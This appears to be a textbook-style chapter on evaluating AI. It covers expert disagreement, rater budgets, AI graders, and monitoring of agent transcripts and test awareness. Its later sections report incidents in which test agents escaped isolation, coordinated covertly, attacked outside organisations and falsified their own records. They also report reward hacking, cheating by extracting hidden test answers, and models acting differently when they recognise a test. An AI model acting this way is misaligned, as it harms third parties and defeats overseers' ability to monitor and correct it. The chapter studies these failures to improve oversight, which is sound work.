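Competent experts may also disagree. Suppose three pharmacists carefully read a chatbot's answers, which recommend another painkiller. Two find this helpful, while the third thinks a chatbot shouldn't recommend a medicine without knowing the patient's history. If 40% of all pharmacists shared her view, a random panel of three, deciding by majority vote, would fail such an answer about 35% of the time, depending on who was on it. A panel of 100 would almost always pass the answer, but the result wouldn't show that two in five pharmacists object. Either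 someone has to decide what the chatbot should do, or the testers should report the split.

Testers can find out which explanation applies. They can have the pharmacists grade the disputed answers again some weeks later, without seeing their earlier verdicts, because careless verdicts will often change. They can then ask those who still disagree for their reasons. If the pharmacists read the rule differently, a clearer rule should remove the disagreement. Any disagreement that remains is probably a real difference of opinion.

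### Disagreement about wellbeing

ImpactBench, a benchmark of how chatbots affect their users, shows two of these causes at work. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, had an AI grader judge 48,540 simulated conversations with ten models against 809 criteria. Nineteen outside experts, in fields such as psychology and communication, reviewed a sample that covered 18 of the criteria. For four criteria, panels of four or five experts graded the same nine conversations as pass, borderline or fail:

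| Criterion | Pairs of experts who agreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Helps the user learn step by step | 44.4% | 0.121 |
| Encourages real-world social connection | 70.0% | 0.497 |
| Suggests breaks or limits | 70.4% | 0.538 |
| Corrects false impressions of intimacy | 73.3% | 0.521 |

These figures are imprecise because there were nine conversations per criterion, but none is close to 0.67. The experts' comments suggest why. Some asked whether "real-world" connection includes talking to people online, and others wanted a clearer line between supporting a learner's reasoning and giving instructions. Better definitions could settle both points. The experts also questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful. A clearer definition can't resolve that disagreement, because it is about values.

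The AI grader agreed with the majority of experts in 83.3% of cases, with a kappa of 0.667. Only 36 conversations had more than one expert reviewer. If the 83.3% comes from these, the grader agreed with the majority in 30 of 36, and the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 92%. The grader was also fairly consistent, giving the same verdict all three times for 82.5% of the 240 conversations it judged repeatedly, though consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

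### When three psychiatrists cannot agree

The stakes are higher when a chatbot replies to someone who may be suicidal. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists scored 360 responses by four AI models to invented messages about mental health, using the same detailed standard for eight qualities. Agreement was low, with ICCs from 0.087 to 0.295 and an alpha of −0.203 for one quality. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm and least about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

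In interviews, some psychiatrists said they put safety first, while others gave priority to keeping the person engaged or emphasised the person's culture. Jafari and colleagues conclude that an average of such scores is an arithmetic compromise that erases the reasoning behind them. For example, a response that sends the person straight to a crisis line might get 5 points from one psychiatrist and 2 from another, while a blander response gets 4 and 3. Both average 3.5, even though the psychiatrists disagree much more about the first.

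The interviews are good evidence that experts can disagree because they hold different principles, but they don't rule out other causes. A professional who has to justify a score can usually find a coherent reason for it, even if she would have scored the response differently a week later. Some of the disagreement came from consistent differences in strictness, with gaps of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. Testers can correct for these by comparing each score with the rater's own average. A sample of three psychiatrists is enough to show that such differences exist, but too small to show how common they are in the profession.

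### How many raters are enough?

Averaging the scores of several raters makes the result more reliable. If one rater's scores have a reliability of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula, which Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter on evaluating AI, *Reliability*, covers, estimates how many raters' scores must be averaged to reach a given reliability. If the psychiatrists' ICCs measure the reliability of one rater, testers would need to average the ratings of ten psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.8 on the quality they agreed on most, and of 42 on the one they agreed on least. The average would then be precise, but the psychiatrists would still disagree with each other.

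Experts' time is limited, so testers have to choose between more raters per item and more items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, a study by researchers from Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology, simulated this choice:

1. They fitted probability distributions to existing data in which several people had labelled each item. One dataset contains 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety.
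2. From these distributions, they generated artificial human ratings and the outputs of two models, one of which they made worse by a set amount.
3. They divided fixed budgets in different ways. A budget of 1,000 ratings could pay for one rating on each of 1,000 items or 20 ratings on each of 50.
4. For each division, they checked whether the test found a statistically significant difference between the models (p < 0.05).

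The best division depended on the metric. Accuracy measures how often a model matches the label most people chose. Total variation measures how far the model's distribution of answers is from the people's. If 60% of people would call a comment toxic and a model puts the figure at 90%, the total variation is 0.3. The table gives the smallest budget that detected a fairly large difference between the models and the number of raters per item that worked best with that budget.

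| Data | Accuracy: ratings in total | Accuracy: raters per item | Total variation: ratings in total | Total variation: raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness across cultures | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

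Korn and Welty (2026), summarising the study for a wider audience in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that the usual three to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often require more than ten. This applies to metrics that capture the range of opinion. For accuracy, one or two raters per item worked best on four of the five datasets, and the rest of the budget was better spent on more items.

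The best divisions of ratings for total variation would leave very few items in a real test. With 500 ratings and 80 raters per item, the test has six items, and with 250 ratings and 240 raters per item, it has one. That may be enough to tell two simulated models apart, but the simulation measures how reliably a test detects a difference, not whether its questions cover the subject. A medicines test with six questions couldn't adequately cover dosage, interactions and storage for both adults and children.

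Pandita and colleagues haven't checked their results with new ratings because their lab couldn't afford to collect them. They propose a total of 1,000 ratings or fewer as a realistic budget, but this may be optimistic. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that testers need larger budgets once the analysis accounts for differences between individual raters.

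Ten raters per item is often impractical for expert work. In *EuroExec*, each expert spent about five hours on a task, so 12 experts would need about 60 hours per task. Two experts could instead grade everything, and a larger panel could grade the disputed answers and a random sample of the rest. The random sample would help catch cases where the first two experts agree but are both wrong.

### What agreement with the experts proves

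An AI grader can agree with human annotators about as much as they agree with each other. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI, compared its grader with six human annotators on 90 responses. The average kappa was 0.71 between the grader and a human, and 0.76 between two humans. Such a grader could replace one of the annotators without changing the results much. Its verdicts could still be wrong, since the grader and the humans may all overlook the same fault.

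When experts disagree, a grader's measured accuracy also depends on how the testers combine the experts' verdicts. *Tiny Moves* (2026) counts an error only if two human raters both flag it independently. This avoids false alarms, but it can discard many real errors. If each expert finds 70% of the errors and their misses are independent, the rule counts only 49% of the errors, although 91% are caught by at least one expert. A grader that correctly reports an error only one expert noticed would then lose points for it.

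A majority vote can have the same effect. Suppose one pharmacist on a panel of three knows that a patient's antibiotic strengthens her blood thinner, and the other two miss this. The majority approves a dangerous answer, and an AI grader that also misses the interaction gets credit for agreeing. Testers can look up whether the drugs interact, so they should investigate a dissenting verdict about safety before accepting the majority's.

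Testers can even choose the wrong grader if they force experts to pick one verdict when two are reasonable. Suppose 80 of 100 answers are clearly good or bad, and the other 20 could reasonably pass or fail. Grader A judges all 80 clear answers correctly but gives the opposite verdict from the experts on the 20 unclear ones, so it agrees with them 80% of the time. Grader B gets eight of the clear answers wrong but gives the same verdicts as the experts on those 20, so it agrees 92% of the time. Testers who look only at agreement would choose B, although only B made real mistakes.

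Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose letting raters select every verdict they consider reasonable. In an early version of the paper, they tested five commercial models as graders of toxic comments. The grader chosen by the usual method performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method.

Guerdan and colleagues also point out that prediction-powered inference, which uses expert labels to correct an AI grader's pass rate, treats each label as the truth. An estimate that 60% of the answers are good therefore means that experts like those on the panel would pass 60%. Psychiatrists who put safety first might produce a different figure from those who put engagement first.

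### Experts who judge with AI help

AI can also help an expert reach a verdict, for example by pointing out possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by training a language model, the critic, to write critiques of code that another model had written. For code with naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases. The critic also reported errors that didn't exist. People who worked with it reported fewer of these than it did alone, and caught about as many real errors.

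Today's models are far more capable, but the trade-off remains. In an invented example, 20 of 100 answers about medicines contain a dangerous error. A pharmacist working alone finds 12 of them. With an AI critic she finds 17, but she also fails four good answers because she accepts the critic's false alarms, so her total mistakes fall only from eight to seven. A hospital would probably still want the critic, because missing a danger is worse than failing a good answer, but a company that wants an accurate pass rate might decide differently.

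Help from AI causes a different problem when the expert's verdict is supposed to check the AI, because the expert can be swayed by the verdict she is checking. In the earlier example, an AI grader and a pharmacist agreed on 86 of 100 answers. If she had seen the grader's verdicts first and accepted them on half of the 14 disputed answers, they would have agreed on 93, and the grader would have looked better without having improved.

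ImpactBench hints that this happens. Ten experts from the project checked 87 of the AI grader's verdicts. They disagreed with six and were unsure about 11, so they rejected about 8% of the verdicts on which they took a position. The outside experts gave their own verdicts, and their majority differed from the grader about 17% of the time. Seeing the grader's verdict may not be the cause of this gap, because the two groups reviewed different samples and the first group worked on the project. Researchers could test for the effect by randomly assigning experts to see the grader's verdict before or after giving their own.

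The engineers who audited SWE-bench Pro avoided some of this influence by forming their own opinions first. They could still change their minds afterwards, so it would be useful to record both their first and final verdicts. Testers can also mix deliberately false warnings in with the AI's real ones. If a pharmacist accepts six of 20 false warnings, the testers know that she needs more time per answer, or that she should see the AI's suggestions only after giving her own verdict.

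## Who watches a test while it runs, and who reads the record?

Experts who grade finished answers do not see how a system reached them. An AI agent takes many steps, using tools such as a command line, before it reports a result. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome, which is the state of things when the trial ends. For example, an agent may report that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A program can check the database, but someone has to read the transcript to find out what went wrong.

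### What a score leaves out

A low score can result from a flaw in the test. Suppose the booking tool crashes in 20 of 100 trials and the agent succeeds in 72 of the other 80. It scores 72%, although it succeeds 90% of the time when the tool works. Anthropic advises testers to suspect a flaw in the task when a leading model fails all of many attempts. An agent can also fail by finding a better solution than the test's designers expected, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in a booking task when it found a loophole in the airline's policy that helped the customer.

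A high score can be just as misleading. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that had to recreate a software package. It obtained and copied the original code, and received a high reward. Developers call this reward hacking, and a reader of the transcript could see the copying, which the score did not show. A model may also behave differently because it has detected that it is being tested.

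Someone who reads the transcript afterwards can correct a score but can't undo what an agent did during the test. In the summer of 2026, two companies discovered that agents in their tests had attacked real organisations.

### The test whose agents attacked Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software. To measure the models' full ability, it ran them without some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access, but many found ways to communicate with each other and get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents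 took part, mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

The tasks were partly at fault. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the way the instructions require. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198. A broken task in SWE-bench lowered a model's score, but here it gave a persistent agent a reason to look for a solution outside the test.

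The other part was supervision. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* shows that people noticed signs of trouble several times:

| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents going online without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know how significant this was |
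| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline and fixed known weaknesses, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in affected its data |
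| 19–20 July | A new alarm led responders to the agents, and then to the link with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test and informed Hugging Face |

OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face made it public. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff had investigated an alarm in June and let the test continue.

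OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI used what it had learned from the incident to improve the monitors for its investigation. Better monitors might not have helped on 27 June, when the alarm worked and people correctly identified its source but misjudged how serious it was.

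### An internet connection that nobody had checked

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records, and it found three incidents within a day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. The models didn't have to break out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built it, had left it connected to the internet. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access.

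The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to about three months. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact hadn't noticed them either. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set that its first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains why these incidents stayed hidden. The company watched some high-risk tests live, but generally software reviewed only a sample of transcripts after a test ended. Anthropic also mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

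### Who can stop a test

Both companies have changed how they supervise tests. OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in a test or in training by trial and error. Researchers and security engineers respond to the most severe alarms, and are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

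Anthropic has built a monitor that blocks an attempt to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow several rules:

- Check before every test that the environment is isolated.
- Confirm that each task can be solved in principle.
- Say in the instructions which targets and actions are allowed, and tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that there is none.
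- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and end any run that goes beyond the permitted scope.

The second rule requires a security expert, since it is not always obvious whether a weakness in a program can be exploited. Software can handle much of the fourth rule and reacts faster than a person. It makes sense for software to stop a test and for a person to decide whether to restart it, because an unnecessary pause usually does far less harm than an attack on a hospital or a bank.

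False alarms could still undermine this arrangement. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of 20,000 runs, experts who spend 30 minutes on each of the 100 false alarms will lose 50 hours. People who see that many may begin to dismiss real alarms. Anthropic found that human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about faulty training environments, which then stayed in use longer than they should have.

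### Finding a few bad runs among millions

After a test, people can read a random sample of transcripts. This works well for common faults but badly for rare ones. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4% chance of including any of those six.

Testers therefore use AI to search for rare events. After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million of them (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

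That is some evidence that the search works, but four cases are too few to measure how much it misses. A search that missed half of all incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The known incidents may also be easier to find than others, since earlier searches had already found them. Testers could get a better estimate by hiding, say, 100 realistic transcripts of misbehaviour among the real ones and counting how many the AI finds.

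Such a check is worthwhile because AI monitors have missed known cases. Anthropic tested its new transcript monitors on the summer's incidents, and they missed the one that worried the company most. In that incident, Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Its written reasoning kept describing its surroundings as a simulation, which misled the monitor. METR used an AI classifier to find transcripts where agents had falsified the record of their own actions. The classifier found 96 but missed several that the investigators already knew about.

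When an AI reader reports something, a person has to confirm it. The quoted passage is rarely enough, because an agent's action may make sense only given what it did hours earlier. The person should read the original transcript around the passage and compare it with records that the agent could not alter, such as network logs kept elsewhere. A security expert may also have to judge whether a command was a harmless check or the start of an attack.

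### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face case shows how hard this is on a large scale. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (words or parts of words) long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need about 65 years to read them all.

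The investigators had AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. The agents searched for patterns, picked out passages and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The three investigators inspected some of those passages and checked the agents' conclusions where they could. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

To check that they had the right transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection produced well over 95% of the message board's activity. A small random sample works well for a simple check of completeness like this one.

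The AI readers' judgement was a bigger problem. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they read about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and had given the change a harmless-looking description. One AI reader's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reader then suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem.

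The results also depended on the definition used. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were about 50%, but they used looser criteria and included some other ways of manipulating the scoring. As with any other metric, someone has to decide which definition suits the question.

METR thinks that a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the AI readers' errors. It also says that the investigation would have been impossible in the available time without the AI readers. So METR's experience supports using AI to read transcripts, but not relying on the AI's reports without checking them.

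GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the transcripts, was also the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying in its analysis, but is not confident that it would have noticed any lies. Having another developer's model read a sample of the transcripts would reduce this risk, if the company that owns them allowed it.

The investigators list several things that they could not establish:

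- whether agents had falsified records more skilfully than in the small, obvious tests that turned up in about 7% of the transcripts;
- whether any agent had managed to erase part of its transcript;
- whether a few agents running other models had taken part;
- why so many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

The agreed scope excluded other questions, including how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and whether its response was adequate. METR also did not check OpenAI's own report. The dates in the table above therefore come mainly from OpenAI, and no independent investigator has confirmed its explanation of why the supervision failed.

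OpenAI also controlled much of the evidence. It first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had selected, and the investigators substantially revised their report after receiving a broader set. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published version, although METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR accepted no payment, but it says that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some decisions about the text.

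The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators in future cases to be able to run the models involved, see complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the OpenAI case, investigators could not run the model that did most of the attacking. Anthropic has agreed to a longer investigation of its own four incidents, initially eight weeks. METR will have access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it.

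### When a model recognises the test

Even a complete and honest transcript can be hard to interpret if the model has recognised the test, which METR (2026) calls evaluation awareness in a March review of Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. Good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the test would have brought out bad behaviour, a quality called sensitivity. METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about sensitivity in its review of an earlier version of the report (METR, 2026).

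METR was more confident in its March review because the public had used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's fourth incident, which happened during a test in January, involved an early version of the same model. It shows that the absence of known incidents means little unless somebody has searched for them, though it doesn't contradict METR's statement about public use.

The simplest way to detect evaluation awareness is to look for remarks about a test in the model's written reasoning. Researchers can also question the model afterwards, or examine its internal activity for signs that it represents its situation differently from how it describes it. They can also restart the model from some point in the transcript with different evidence and see whether it acts differently.

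Anthropic used all of these on Claude Mythos 5, which had made the opposite mistake and described real systems as part of a test. In July, Anthropic wrote that the model believed this, but it later withdrew the claim because it had relied on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Researchers changed the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real, but the model stopped attacking them only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw individual pieces of the same evidence, without the preceding transcript, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

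When OpenAI compared models' behaviour in a test and in real use, models that often reason about the test respected warnings less often in the test than in real use. OpenAI suggests that this gap is partly explained by what a model thinks the test measures. For example, a model that thinks the test measures ability might treat a warning as an obstacle, while one that thinks it measures obedience would stop. Awareness of being tested can therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

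A model can also be wrong about what the test rewards. Many ExploitGym agents had already found the correct answer but spent days trying to make it look legitimately obtained, because they expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. OpenAI's version had no such check.

A person who reads the transcripts can find out when a model mentions a test, what reasons it gives and what it does next. Suppose a model mentions a test in 60 of 200 runs and ignores a warning in 18 of those 60 (30%), but in only 14 of the other 140 (10%). The reader can't conclude that recognising the test caused the difference, because the tasks that look most artificial may also be the hardest to finish without ignoring a warning. The model may also have recognised the test in some of the other 140 runs without mentioning it. To find the cause, testers would have to run the same tasks again with the signs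 of a test removed.

Removing every sign that a model is being tested is difficult. OpenAI has models continue real conversations while another model simulates the responses of their tools, but inconsistencies in those responses can still reveal the test. Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, in which Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, behaved similarly about 30% of the time, and only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so their transcripts can't show what they would have done to a real company.

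## Who decides what a result means?

When Mythos 5.1 attacks a simulated company, one reader may conclude that the model is dangerous and another that it can recognise a simulation. Ordinary scores also need interpretation, because someone has to decide how to count an unusual attempt, which comparison is fair and how much doubt a company may accept before it has to act. Competent people can decide these things differently and reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

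### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. Its best-known metric is the 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time a person would need for tasks that the agent completes half of the time. An agent with a two-hour horizon may take only ten minutes to finish a task that would take a person two hours.

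METR gives an agent software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is 0 and the probability of success is 50%.

In June 2026, METR (2026) used this method on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended mostly on how it scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment, or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested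 with the same type of harness.

| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

An invented example shows how a few attempts can make such a difference. Suppose an agent solves 90% of the tasks that take a person one hour. In ten attempts at 16-hour tasks, it solves four honestly, cheats on four and fails two. Its success rate on the long tasks is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the testers discard the attempts where it cheated, and 80% if cheating counts as success. Fitting the curve to the two groups of tasks gives horizons of about 10, 57 and 1,800 hours, respectively. The last two are extrapolations, because in those cases the agent's success rate is still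 above 50% on the longest tasks in the test.

Each way of scoring has merits and drawbacks. A company that wants an agent to do honest work should count cheating as failure. But this may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that cheated might also have succeeded without cheating. Counting cheating as success avoids this problem but rewards a skill that may be useless elsewhere, because real projects seldom have a hidden answer to extract. Discarding the attempts avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. It also makes Sol look better than it is if Sol cheated mainly on tasks it couldn't solve.

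METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. They depend on how much of the cheating METR detected, and it believes the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. The highest estimate is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR still reached a conclusion about risk. It inferred that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and from the long-term trend in AI. It therefore did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it met the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This expert judgement relied mostly on evidence from outside the test. It seems reasonable, but the argument from the trend would be weakest in the most important case, when a model suddenly moves ahead of the trend.

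The cheating itself also needed interpretation. METR found it partly reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly and that OpenAI noticed and reported similar incidents, because this suggested OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that working out what good or bad behaviour in a test means takes deep access to a developer's internal systems, which testers normally don't get before a release.

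Even a precise time horizon would leave open what it means for everyday work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than METR's trend would suggest. He objects to what people infer from the horizon, and his argument doesn't show that METR miscounted. METR has its own doubts about measurement. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

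### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Two testers can score attempts the same way and still get different results if they use different harnesses. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks, published scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026.

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. The score depends on whether the player succeeds and how many actions it needs.

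ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses. In the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations so the model can keep using its earlier work.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
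| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |
| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |

The two published scores are the best from each harness, and they come from different levels of reasoning effort. Changing only the harness changes the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 45 points at high effort.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers under the same minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The 62.7% is therefore more useful to a researcher comparing companies' models, while a business that plans to use Astra with those features would learn more from the 99.9%, at least for tasks that resemble these games.

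The choice of harness was already controversial before Astra. OpenAI objected in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness made GPT-5.6 Sol look much weaker than it was. In one game, no leading model on the leaderboard got past the first level, but Sol solved all six with OpenAI's harness. ARC Prize holds that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that can acquire any skill a human can and just as efficiently, should also succeed under the Standard conditions. A shared harness can disadvantage a model built to work with a different kind of memory, but a developer's own features make it hard to tell how much of a score is due to the model.

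Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is a common mistake. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW admits that it published the comparison itself. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. OpenAI's two settings tripled Sol's score in the company's own experiment. Tripling 7.8% gives only about 23%, so Astra probably has a large lead in either harness.

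Comparing Astra with people involves further choices. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who completed each level. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of the levels. Excluding people who gave up on a level probably makes the human standard harder to beat. But Astra could keep notes, while the people had no scratch pad. An accurate summary would be that Astra with notes is more efficient than the median successful player without them.

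ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many real problems lack.

### Nine successes in a biology laboratory

A result can also be hard to interpret even when testers fix the conditions and the main metric in advance. This happened in the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps beginners do biology that could be misused. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. They chose this design because good benchmark scores don't show whether a beginner can get useful help from a model during long practical work. Earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had usually involved ten people or fewer, or had been short.

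The preregistered primary outcome was whether a participant completed the core series of laboratory tasks. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the main comparison is based on nine successes.

With so few successes, the lack of a significant difference does not rule out a moderate effect. A 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. Even if AI had doubled the true success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase. An 80% chance would require roughly 320 people per group.

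Hong and colleagues later combined the results of the separate tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, which fits the interval well, the probability that AI helped at all is about 85%, and the probability that it at least doubled the chance of success is 13%.

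This second analysis uses more of the data, because someone who succeeds at only some tasks still contributes information. But researchers who choose an analysis after seeing the results can pick, even unintentionally, the one that makes the results look most interesting. The 1.4 therefore deserves less weight than a result of the same size from a planned analysis.

A careful reader would conclude that the models of mid-2025 rarely enabled beginners to complete this work, since 73 of the 77 people who had them failed. The models may have helped somewhat with individual tasks, but the trial can't establish that. A very large effect is unlikely, because if the true success rate with AI had been 30%, for example, four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been extremely improbable. Someone who wants to reassure the public could instead say that AI gave no significant help, and someone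 who wants to warn the public could say that AI increased success by 40%.

The trial provides much weaker evidence about later models. It can't set an upper limit on how much they help, because newer models may give better advice and people may have become better at using them. Benchmarks alone can't fill this gap. Leading models were already outperforming experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting, yet beginners who used such models in the trial seldom finished. Finding out whether a 2026 model makes a practical difference to beginners requires another trial, preferably with more people or an easier primary outcome.

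### How Anthropic judged a biological threshold

Companies can't always wait for such a trial, because they release new models every few months. Before each release they must decide whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. They explain these decisions in system cards, documents about a model's abilities and risks.

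Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of one model on 9 November. Fable is open to all users and has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. In the system card, Anthropic considers whether the model crosses the CB-2 threshold, which concerns help with developing novel chemical and biological weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in his AI newsletter, quotes the main evidence.

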